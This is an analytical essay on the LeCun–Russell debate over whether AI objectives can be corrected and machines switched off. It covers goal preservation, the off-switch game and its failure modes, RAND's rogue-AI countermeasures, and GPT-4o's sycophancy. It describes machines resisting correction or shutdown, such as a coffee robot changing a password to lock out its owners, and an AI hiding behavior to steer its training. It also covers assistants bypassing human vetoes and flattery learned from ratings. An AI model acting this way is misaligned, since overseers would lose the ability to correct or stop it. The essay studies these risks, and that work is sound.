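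Guardrails also depend on the machine's predictions. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun said that almost no current agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Researchers have tested part of the idea by adding such predictions to agents built on language models, though this is not LeCun's design. *SafePred* (2026) reports that predicting outcomes made computer-using agents safer, but that the method depended on the quality of its reasoning and of the safety policy people had written for it. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily improve safety, and it sometimes kept agents from finishing their tasks. LeCun could reasonably answer that language models make poor world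 models. A better world model would help the coffee robot avoid scalding people, but it would also let the robot predict more accurately that nobody can reach a switch behind a locked door.

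## Could a bad objective be corrected, or the machine stopped, in time?

LeCun didn't expect designers to get every objective right the first time. In three of his five points in the Facebook thread, he said people could respond to a mistake by adding new terms to the objective, attacking the machine physically, or sending a second machine against it. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he called these a "partial list of escalating solutions" for the unlikely event that the safeguards failed.

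### Law, education and firmware

LeCun thought people had thousands of years of practice at correcting bad objectives. Parents teach children how to behave. Laws add penalties to people's existing objectives, and the wish for social acceptance restrains many people. Societies even correct the objectives of corporations and governments.

He argued that machines would be "much, much easier" to control than people. Law and education can only influence a person's goals from outside, whereas engineers can rewrite a machine's goals directly by changing its firmware, or built-in software. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave well without reprogramming it.

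Education works on children because they start with motives it can build on. Most want their parents' approval and dislike seeing others hurt. LeCun himself said that education and laws "complement the hardwired terms" that evolution built into us. A robot that values only coffee has no such motives, so its designers would have to supply them.

Laws restrain people largely because the state is much stronger than any one of them. A penalty doesn't deter a thief who is sure of never being caught. Large companies are harder to restrain, and Bengio noted in the thread that very powerful ones often act "legally but immorally". Russell went further, writing that Facebook's platform belongs to a profit-maximizing corporation, which "means we cannot switch it off". That is an exaggeration, since governments can ban a website and some have banned Facebook, but it is harder than switching off a household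 machine.

LeCun's point about firmware is a good one if the objective is a formula in a file, as it would be in parts of the machine he later designed. But no single line of a trained neural network specifies its objective, and engineers who dislike its behavior usually have to train it further and see what happens. Their big advantage over parents is that they can keep a copy of an earlier version and go back to it.

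### Would the machine allow the change?

People can correct a machine's objective only if the machine doesn't prevent it. Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) both argue that an agent with a fixed goal has an instrumental reason to keep that goal, just as it has a reason to keep running. The agent evaluates any proposed change by its current goal, which would usually be served less well if it pursued a different one.

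Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 1 for every cup, and its future rewards total 100 after discounting. Its owners now prefer tea and may rewrite its objective before the first delivery. The present objective gives no reward for tea, so under that objective a rewrite would reduce the total to zero, just as switching the robot off would. If the robot can lock its owners out by using one step to change a password, the total is 99. Changing the password therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of a rewrite is above 1 percent.

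LeCun had smaller changes in mind. Suppose the owners only want to add a rule that the robot must wait for people to pass in the corridor, which would slow it down and make it lose 5 of the 100 cups. Locking the owners out still loses it one cup, so doing so is worthwhile only if the chance of the new rule is above 20 percent. The robot would have no reason to resist a better map of the building. LeCun's preference for frequent, minor adjustments makes sense on these figures. But the more a correction would change what the robot does, the more reason the robot has to block it, and a badly wrong objective needs a big correction.

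Making the objective trainable doesn't avoid the problem. If the machine judges its plans by the objective it has learned so far, it has an incentive to avoid training that would change that objective. If it judges them by the objective it will eventually have learned, it has an incentive to steer its training toward one that is easy to satisfy, for instance by hiding behavior its handlers would want to correct.

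As with the off switch, a machine with an incentive to resist a change will do so only if it understands that the change is coming and has some way to prevent it. Designers may also be able to remove the incentive. Rainbow, one of the two programs that DeepMind tested in its warehouse, learned from interruptions in a way that kept it from learning to avoid them, and a similar method might make a machine indifferent to updates. So LeCun may be right that objectives can stay updatable. But engineers would have to design the machine to accept updates, and LeCun wrote as if it would accept them automatically.

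Nobody in the two comment threads that Pace copied argued that a machine might resist a change of objective. Olds and Russell talked about machines that resist shutdown. Bengio came nearest when he wrote that future AI systems might surpass human intellect in ways that "could foil our attempts at setting objective functions". LeCun answered that other AI systems could then set the objectives. That doesn't help if a machine already has a bad objective and prevents anyone from replacing it.

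Near the end of the thread, LeCun offered Russell four points on which he thought they might agree. He numbered them from zero:

- (0) Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- (1) Objective functions must therefore be updatable.
- (2) People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- (3) There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children, instead of by programming.

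He thought they perhaps still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing powerful systems with "badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives".

Russell could have accepted point (0), since his own argument begins there. He would presumably have wanted (1) as well, but it is a requirement with no explanation of how to meet it. The "somehow" suggests that LeCun couldn't see how an objective would become unmodifiable unless somebody foolishly made it so. It could happen through goal preservation, or because people who benefit from an objective defend it, as Facebook's managers did when employees wanted to extend a change to its ranking formula. Pace's copy has no reply from Russell to the four points.

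### Attacking the machine

LeCun's fourth point was that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to physical attack, even by something less intelligent. He wrote, "A virus is infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you."

Intelligence doesn't make anything invulnerable, but it helped people wipe out smallpox, because they could study the virus, which had no such ability. A virus is also hard to fight partly because it is tiny and copies itself, so it resembles a rogue program more than the people trying to destroy one.

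A machine is easiest to attack physically when its owners control the computers it runs on. The system OpenAI describes in *Control Room* can halt the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but somebody first has to notice the problem and make that decision. A powerful AI also runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

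The hardest case is a machine that has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do about one on its own and at short notice. The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings might still shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. People would also lose the power grid and the equipment they needed to keep fighting.

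Another option is to shut down the root servers of the Domain Name System, which turns website names into numerical addresses. But that system exists for human convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Vermeer's paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, so it doesn't refute LeCun. Those measures might work very well against a machine that hasn't yet copied itself elsewhere, but people would have to take them before the machine had done much to show that it was dangerous.

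### Police for machines

LeCun's last fallback was a second machine "designed solely to neutralize" the first. He wrote that the second machine would win every time, given similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". Zador's "protector robots" were a more physical version of the same idea.

Russell had joked that the NRA would approve of Zador's solution. The gun lobby is known for arguing that the only thing that stops a bad guy with a gun is a good guy with a gun. Bengio took Russell to mean that people might be worse off with protector robots, since these would carry weapons and could have bad objectives too. LeCun rejected the military comparison. He wrote that the defenders would be like police whose "jurisdiction" would be "strictly AI systems, not humans".

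Bengio's reading points to a real difficulty, because a protector robot needs an objective too. Zador proposed one "solely focused" on preventing other robots from killing humans. A protector that took this literally could destroy every other robot, including the harmless ones. Like the coffee robot, it would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prevent killings while it is off. A safeguard term limiting its jurisdiction to machines is as hard to write as the others. For example, if a rogue AI were running on a hospital's computers, attacking it would endanger patients even though the target was a machine.

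The police comparison also leaves out the courts and governments that supervise human police. Courts and governments can do this because no police force is smarter than everyone else combined. A machine that polices a superintelligence would have to be roughly as intelligent as the superintelligence.

The claim that specialists win is partly right. A neural network of a given size will usually recognize cats better if it doesn't also have to recognize dogs, and a pocket calculator beats any mathematician at long division. But stopping an intelligent opponent may require almost any skill, because the opponent can choose how to fight. A defender that knew only about hacking would be useless against a machine that persuaded a technician to copy a file.

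Vermeer calls this kind of defender "hunter/killer AI" and says it would have to break into the computers running the rogue AI, disable that AI and stay under human control throughout. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may be incompatible, since a defender with less independence than its opponent might lose.

But Vermeer also gives LeCun a better argument than specialization. The defending AI could have whole data centers to itself, while the rogue AI would have to use computing power from machines it had broken into. This might make up for the restrictions on the defender. LeCun needn't have assumed that the two would have similar resources. Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown.

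### Can one AI set another's objective?

LeCun replied to Bengio that AI systems could set the objectives of other, equally powerful ones, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs".

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces pictures of faces, for instance, and the discriminator tries to tell them from photographs of real people. The generator learns from the fakes that the discriminator catches, and the discriminator learns from the ones it misses. LeCun compares the powerful machine to the generator. A second machine, like the discriminator, sets the first machine's objective by judging what it does.

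Bengio, who co-authored the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, replied that such judges tend to be biased, meaning that they make systematic errors. If engineers stop training the discriminator and let the generator keep optimizing against it, he wrote, the generator will "converge to a single mode", repeatedly producing one kind of picture that this particular discriminator rates very highly. Engineers can prevent this by also rewarding variety. But the example shows that a network can be decent at judging the pictures it trained on and still be a bad guide to the best possible picture.

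Bengio's other example was the critic in actor-critic reinforcement learning. A2C, the program that learned to disable its off switch in DeepMind's warehouse, uses this method. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* predicts how much reward to expect. Suppose the critic predicts 5 points from a certain position and the actor's move earns 7. Training makes that move more likely, because it earned 2 points more than predicted. If the critic should have predicted 6, every move from that position looks a point better than it is, but the best move still ranks highest. The actual reward decides which moves are good, and the prediction only makes learning less erratic, which is what Bengio meant when he wrote that the critic serves as a baseline "to reduce the variance" and not as an objective. An actor trained to maximize a fixed critic's predictions would learn to seek out positions that the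 critic overrates.

Bengio put this a little too broadly, since some actor-critic methods do train the actor to maximize the critic's predictions. But these methods keep correcting the critic against real rewards, so they support his main point that a fixed critic is a poor objective.

LeCun never wrote that his second machine would stop learning, so he could have answered that it would keep up with the first. But a discriminator improves by studying real photographs, and nobody has comparable examples of what a superintelligent machine should do, especially in situations no human has faced. Somebody would also have to give the second machine its own objective. Pace's copy contains no reply from LeCun to Bengio's technical objection.

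### Bengio between the two sides

Bengio had tried earlier to sum up the argument, including the exchange about instincts and subgoals. By his account, LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid not to program proper "laws of robotics". Russell was concerned that there would always be a gap between such laws and what people want, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could exploit it.

Zador agreed with much of this summary, which is fair but leaves out LeCun's claim that people could update a bad objective. The omission may be one reason nobody examined that claim more closely.

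Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle misaligned objectives. He wasn't sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they eventually would. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success, while Russell was "not satisfied with taking such an existential risk".

Neither LeCun nor Zador had put a number on the risk. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everybody alive in 2019 amounts to nearly 8 million deaths on average, which would justify a lot of research. If LeCun's three fallbacks (updating the objective, attacking the machine and sending a defender) each worked nine times out of ten, all three would fail more often than the one time in a thousand expected if their failures were independent. A machine clever enough to block an update would probably also be good at hiding its copies and outwitting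 a defender.

The two sides also disagreed about how large the risk was, although the remark suggests they differed only in how much risk they would accept. Russell had written that there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine, so he evidently thought the chance of success was much lower than 99.9 percent.

Bengio worried about stupid or power-hungry people whether or not AI became superintelligent. He pointed to companies that lie to sell cigarettes or oil, and feared that AI would concentrate more power in one person or organization. He proposed fining companies that harm the common good even when they break no law, and preventing any person, company or AI from becoming too powerful.

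This worry also affects LeCun's first fallback, although Bengio didn't make the connection. If a machine's handlers can easily change its objective, so can a thief who steals their password, or a boss who wants the machine to serve only them. Making the objective harder to change would help stop such people, but it could also delay the engineers who need to fix a mistake.

Bengio gave two reasons for his closing warning that growing power leaves less time to react. He wrote that smarter agents can more easily exploit a badly chosen objective, and that the damage, which was limited and local when only weak humans made mistakes, may come to threaten all of society.

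This is a strong objection to LeCun's point (2). Correcting bad effects "whenever they emerge" works if people notice and survive them. When early jetliners lost their wings, engineers could study the wreckage and fix the other planes, but they couldn't have done so if the first accident had brought down every plane. LeCun might have answered that AI will become powerful gradually, so people will see small failures and learn from them before large ones happen.

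### The chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct one of these smaller failures in a hurry. An update to GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Its replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

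According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as accuracy and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

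The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

LeCun could claim this as a success for nearly everything he had recommended. OpenAI saw a bad effect it hadn't foreseen and reversed it in less than a week. The company then promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to revise the objective itself, by changing how it used feedback and giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. GPT-4o did nothing to stop any of this, but it had no obvious way to do so, and its inaction is therefore weak evidence about a machine that could prevent its own replacement.

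Russell could reply that capable people had again chosen a bad objective, and that their tests had failed to catch it. The automated tests mostly looked good, and a small group of early users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release, even though its published guidelines for models discouraged sycophancy.

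Russell had also warned of a similar problem in the 2019 thread, where he advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because the learner "will learn how to manipulate the human to maximize its objective". GPT-4o's training favored the answers that people rewarded, and people often reward flattery, so its flattery didn't require any intent to manipulate.

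The correction also depended on the flattery being obvious. A user who gets a wrong train time from a chatbot can find out and complain, but one whose bad business plan it praised may well give it a thumbs-up. A model that flattered people more subtly might have scored just as well in OpenAI's tests and stayed in use for months, because the flattery would have raised the ratings that were supposed to reveal its faults.

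OpenAI could revert to an earlier version with little technical difficulty because it had kept that version and ran the model on computers it controlled. Persuading people to give up a model was harder. When the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August to make way for GPT-5, so many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

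## Did Russell's own proposal answer the skeptics?

LeCun wanted people to be able to correct a machine's objective whenever it caused trouble, while Russell wanted to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said there was "no hope" of working out in advance the right value function, which scores every way the world might turn out by how much people would like it. His case requires only the weaker claim that designers can't be sure they have got the function right.

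Russell proposed dropping the standard model and building machines with uncertain objectives, which would have to infer what people want from their behavior. He added that such a machine should be "minimally invasive", leaving alone the parts of the world "whose value is unclear". A robot fetching coffee would go around a flower bed in its path, even if nobody had told it that flowers matter.

Doubt alone wouldn't make the robot so careful. If the owner seemed as likely to be pleased as annoyed by trampled flowers, the two possibilities would cancel out, and the robot would take the shortcut to save a few seconds. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, accepts the general point that a machine unable to learn more about its objective can simply use the average of the possibilities. Uncertainty changes its behavior only if it can learn more, for instance by asking. The robot might also reason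 that people have mostly arranged their surroundings as they like them, so a careless change will probably make things worse.

### The comparison with externalities

Russell wrote that economists make essentially his point when they talk about externalities. A factory owner who pays for coal but not for the neighbors' dirty laundry will produce too much smoke. Governments can tax smoke because it is fairly easy to measure, although Russell noted that a tax may fail if the polluter is too powerful. He thought a system that manipulates what people want or believe would be much harder to tax, because nobody knows how to put a price on the damage.

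A pollution tax works like one of LeCun's safeguard terms, since somebody has to notice the harm, measure it and attach a penalty. Russell's machine would be more like a factory owner who asks the neighbors about smoke before lighting the furnace. But the comparison also gives some support to LeCun, who had told Russell that these problems "have nothing to do with AI per se" and were partly a matter of law and economics. Governments have reduced a lot of pollution while companies remained just as certain that they wanted to make a profit.

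### The off-switch game

The best argument for uncertain objectives was a mathematical result that Russell had helped to prove three years earlier, and nobody mentioned it in the thread. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell imagine a robot that has a plan and three choices:

- carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it
- switch itself off
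- propose the plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

The robot's reward is the plan's value to the person, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch alone, and the 4 it gains by waiting is the average harm that the person's veto prevents.

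The coffee robot had no such reason to wait, because its objective made no distinction between being switched off by a person and being disabled by lightning. The result in this game depends on the person pressing the switch because the plan is bad. If the person pressed it at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is at all unsure whether the plan is good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the plan is good. *The Veto Variable* argues that a human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, except when the agent has well-founded uncertainty of this kind.

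If a robot is certain the plan is good, acting and waiting are both worth 10. Even a tiny chance that the person will press the switch by mistake then makes acting better.

### When people make mistakes

Now suppose the person misjudges the plan with probability e, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

With a 10 percent chance of error, waiting is still worth 5, compared with 2 for acting. At 40 percent the two are equal, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the person.

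Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a machine much more capable than adults might have reason to treat them like the toddler.

The 40 percent limit is high because the robot in this example is so unsure. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from *Human Compatible* to show how quickly the limit falls as a machine becomes more confident. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18.

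Neth changes the range to between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90 percent sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or fooling herself. The more confident Rob is, the smaller the chance of error needed to make asking worse than booking.

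This does no harm if Rob's confidence is justified. But that confidence depends on Rob's *prior*, the beliefs about people's wishes that its designers gave it at the start. Neth points out that a correct prior is presumably as hard to write as a correct objective, and Russell's proposal was meant to avoid having to get the objective right. The stakes could also be much higher than a hotel bill. *Human Compatible* has an example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange, and a machine that was confident enough that people would accept this might not ask them.

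Designers could make the machine less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Asking also takes up people's time, and they probably wouldn't keep a robot that asked too often. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, describes a household robot that asks whether it should switch off before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. Neth's Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, so it will stop asking if each question leaves Alice worse off by more than that.

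### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey had raised a more basic problem with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game. People need an off switch mainly when something else in the machine has gone wrong, and that fault may also remove the machine's reason to obey.

In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the machine counts the −50 as +54. A machine with this fault calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 in either case, so nothing the person tells it can change its choice. It is still uncertain about what the person wants, as Russell recommends, but that uncertainty no longer affects what it does. If the two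 cases are equally likely, the disaster happens 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the machine could gain.

Designing the machine to obey a shutdown order makes the average positive again, at 0.9, as long as the machine can't avoid situations where people can give the order. Carey wanted a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the machine was faulty. Such a module is much closer to the brake in LeCun's comparison than anything in the off-switch game.

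*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related dispute between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose the robot with the plan worth +10 or −10 can learn what the person wants from their diary. It could disable its off switch, read the diary and act only if the plan is good. If the diary is reliable, this strategy is worth 6, as much as waiting for a perfect judge and more than waiting for one who makes mistakes. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch only while it can learn something from the switch that it can't learn another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in their paper.

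If the robot understands the diary correctly, the person still gets what they want. The danger is that the robot may be wrong about what counts as wanting something. The post imagines an AI that is sure people want the universe full of paper clips in their favorite color. It would readily learn that the color is red, then make red paper clips despite everyone's protests.

Russell replied that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other possibility, which they should never do. He added that if the machine's final estimate of what people want was only 0.1 percent off, people would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that a machine will stop listening once it no longer expects to learn anything worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. He thought that any learning rule people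 now know how to write would leave it far from human values at that point.

Russell is right that the paper-clip AI is badly designed. But "designers should never do that" is much the same answer LeCun gave him in 2019. Russell had a better reply to the charge that he had only replaced the problem of writing the right objective with the problem of writing the right learning rule. He wrote that nobody can work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, but that people can write down a method for finding it and prove that the method works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that it would make a machine accept shutdown if the rule was wrong.

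Russell's proposal also faces a practical difficulty, because nobody knows how to make a deep neural network reliably uncertain about what people want. Russell replied that this applies only to systems based on deep learning. He had predicted in *If We Succeed* that the field would return to more modular designs within a decade, but four years later the leading systems are still large neural networks.

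### Longer games and private knowledge

The off-switch game lasts one round, but Freedman and Gleave consider a version that lasts a hundred. If the person rejects the robot's first plan and tells it to switch off, the robot learns that this plan is bad, but it has a reason to stay on because it may have a better one to propose in the next round. Freedman and Gleave can restore obedience by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "yes" and "switch off", because an order to switch off then means that none of the robot's plans is worth carrying out. Even without this change, the robot would probably pause and look for more information instead of carrying out the rejected plan. Pausing is much safer than what Russell's coffee robot does.

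The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

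| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the two share the same goal.

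If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, which would take only one word, always asking would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, the best result. A machine that knew far more than its owners couldn't tell them everything relevant, and Garber and colleagues found that partial remedies can make the assistant defer less often. In some of their examples, this happens when the person knows more or when the assistant can send more messages.

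### Do people have an objective to learn?

Russell's machine has to work out what people want from what they do, and in *If We Succeed* he lists several reasons why this is hard. When a chess player makes a losing move, a machine that assumed people always act on their preferences would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually mold them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Even a perfectly rational person may do something that suits two different goals. An owner who walks to the kitchen, for example, could want either coffee or tea. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a machine can't become certain of the person's goal by watching such an action.

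*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that people may have no single scale of values for a machine to discover. A machine can be unsure which scale somebody uses while still assuming that they have one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how this could weaken a machine's reason to defer. Somebody who has to choose between two things they can't compare may choose differently on different days. The machine would count this as error, and the more often people seem to err, the less it gains by deferring to them. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they can't compare the options.

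They would also rank obedience to a shutdown order above all the machine's other aims. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* goes further and ranks five aims, with deference to people first, keeping the off switch accessible second and the machine's task last. No amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that this works in the one-round game with private knowledge.

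Such rankings bring back fixed safeguards of the kind LeCun favored. They avoid the need to find the right weights, a problem Zador later encountered with Asimov's laws. But they are hardly "simple terms", because designers still have to define what counts as keeping the switch accessible when the robot can lock a door.

### LeCun's trainable objective

LeCun's remedy was closer to Russell's than it appears in the thread, because the objective he proposed had a "trainable part" that would also let machines keep learning from people.

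LeCun and Russell disagreed about what learning would change. Training would change the objective of LeCun's machine, while Russell's would always have the objective of satisfying people's preferences and would learn only what those preferences were. A robot that has learned to value coffee for its own sake has a reason to stop owners who now prefer tea from intervening. Russell's robot would make coffee only because that was its best guess about what its owners wanted. A request for tea would improve that guess, and blocking the request would not help the robot meet its objective.

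Russell's proposal gives the machine a reason to accept correction, while LeCun's depends on people being able to impose it. But that reason applies only to corrections of the machine's beliefs. If engineers found a mistake in the rule it uses to interpret people and tried to replace it, the machine would judge the new rule by the old one and might resist the change. LeCun's demand that objectives be updatable applies to this rule too, but neither he nor Russell explained in the thread how to meet that demand.

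### How the others responded

Bengio told LeCun that he liked Russell's approach. He described a machine that estimates the uncertain consequences of its actions, avoids actions that might hurt people and stays on a conservative course. His description covers the caution in Russell's proposal but omits learning from people, which gives the machine a reason not to disable its off switch.

Rossi wrote that she was "more optimistic than Stuart" about value alignment. She expected combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning to bring it closer, but didn't say whether the machine should be uncertain about its objective.

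LeCun and Zador never discussed uncertainty about objectives in the thread. When Russell repeated his proposal not to build machines according to the standard model, LeCun replied that almost no existing AI system was autonomous. Engineers train a system in advance, he wrote, and it then does its task without regard to the objective, so it cannot depart from what it has learned. This reply gives a reason to think the problem is distant, but it isn't an objection to Russell's solution. LeCun could even have welcomed uncertain objectives as the sort of precaution he expected competent designers to take.

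Designers would still have to use safe designs. In *If We Succeed*, Russell was "less sanguine" about enforcement than about getting researchers and governments to agree on such designs. He wrote that some "Dr. Evil" might remove the safety catch, a worry close to the one Bengio had raised in 2019 about reckless or power-hungry people.

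## Would an intelligent machine understand what people really want?

Russell wanted engineers to build machines that learn what people want. Melanie Mitchell thought that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would already have learned this while becoming intelligent. Her op-ed *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, published in the New York Times on 31 October 2019, criticized both *Human Compatible* and Russell's own op-ed from three weeks earlier, which had made the book's case.

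She picked out one of his examples. People tell a superintelligent climate control system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and it concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thought this machine was an implausible mixture. It is supposed to surpass people in everything, including what Bostrom calls "general wisdom and social skills", and to keep a computer's speed and precision, yet it lacks the common sense of an ordinary adult. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

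1. Human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and nobody can easily separate its parts, which include emotions, desires and a sense of self.
2. A generally intelligent machine would be integrated in a similar way.
3. Engineers therefore couldn't simply "insert" an objective. The machine's objectives would develop along with its other qualities, through living in human society and culture.
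4. General intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and these would temper the machine's pursuit of its objectives.

Most of the argument depends on step 2, which has the least support. Mitchell acknowledges that she "can't prove" her belief that general intelligence, even in a machine, is inseparable from apparent human shortcomings such as emotions and irrational biases.

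Mitchell offers an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter rather than a proof. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer could add fast, and answered, "perhaps not". Our neurons constantly perform complex calculations, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Hofstadter thought this was lucky, because direct access to our neurons would make us "addle-brained". Mitchell infers that a thinking computer would likewise be unable to use its own arithmetic circuits.

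Language models partly support Hofstadter's point. Early ones often got long multiplications wrong, even though their chips did an enormous number of multiplications every second. But a model that can run a calculator program gets the answer at once, as a shopper with a phone does. A thinking machine doesn't need access to its own circuits to be good at sums, so the example doesn't show that it would have to give up a computer's advantages.

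Human history counts against the fourth step. Dictators who organized massacres needed plenty of social judgment to get into power. The third step isn't reassuring by itself, because if engineers can't insert objectives into a machine, they can't insert good ones. Parents can't insert objectives into their children either, and some children grow up to do great harm.

### The conflict with Zador and LeCun

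Zador and LeCun had argued that intelligence serves whatever goals people set for it. On their view, a superintelligent climate machine could carry out the monstrous plan if somebody foolishly gave it the bare objective, but people are safe because competent designers won't do that. Mitchell's argument, as stated, is incompatible with theirs, because it holds that nobody could build such a machine.

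LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments also weaken each other's reassurances. LeCun relied on engineers being able to rewrite a machine's objective, which would be hard if the objective were bound up with everything else the machine had learned. Mitchell includes "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy" among the attributes that are hard to separate from human intelligence. A machine with those attributes might well object to being switched off, which Zador and LeCun had told readers not to expect.

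The two sides could agree on a weaker claim, that a machine could in principle be intelligent without having human values, but that machines that learn from human culture will usually acquire some of both. This is plausible, but it makes the climate machine unlikely, not impossible. LeCun and Mitchell appeared together in Toronto in June 2023 despite the conflict between their arguments. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), they argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. People can reject the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, but those reasons don't combine into a stronger case.

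### The orthogonality thesis

Russell had answered the general idea behind Mitchell's op-ed before it appeared. In his October magazine article, he considers whether a sufficiently intelligent system will develop the right goals on its own, and he credits David Hume with refuting that idea in the eighteenth century. Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a similar point about machines: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because engineers have made it a better driver.

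The example is convincing about cars, but Mitchell could answer that driving is a narrow skill and that she was writing about general intelligence.

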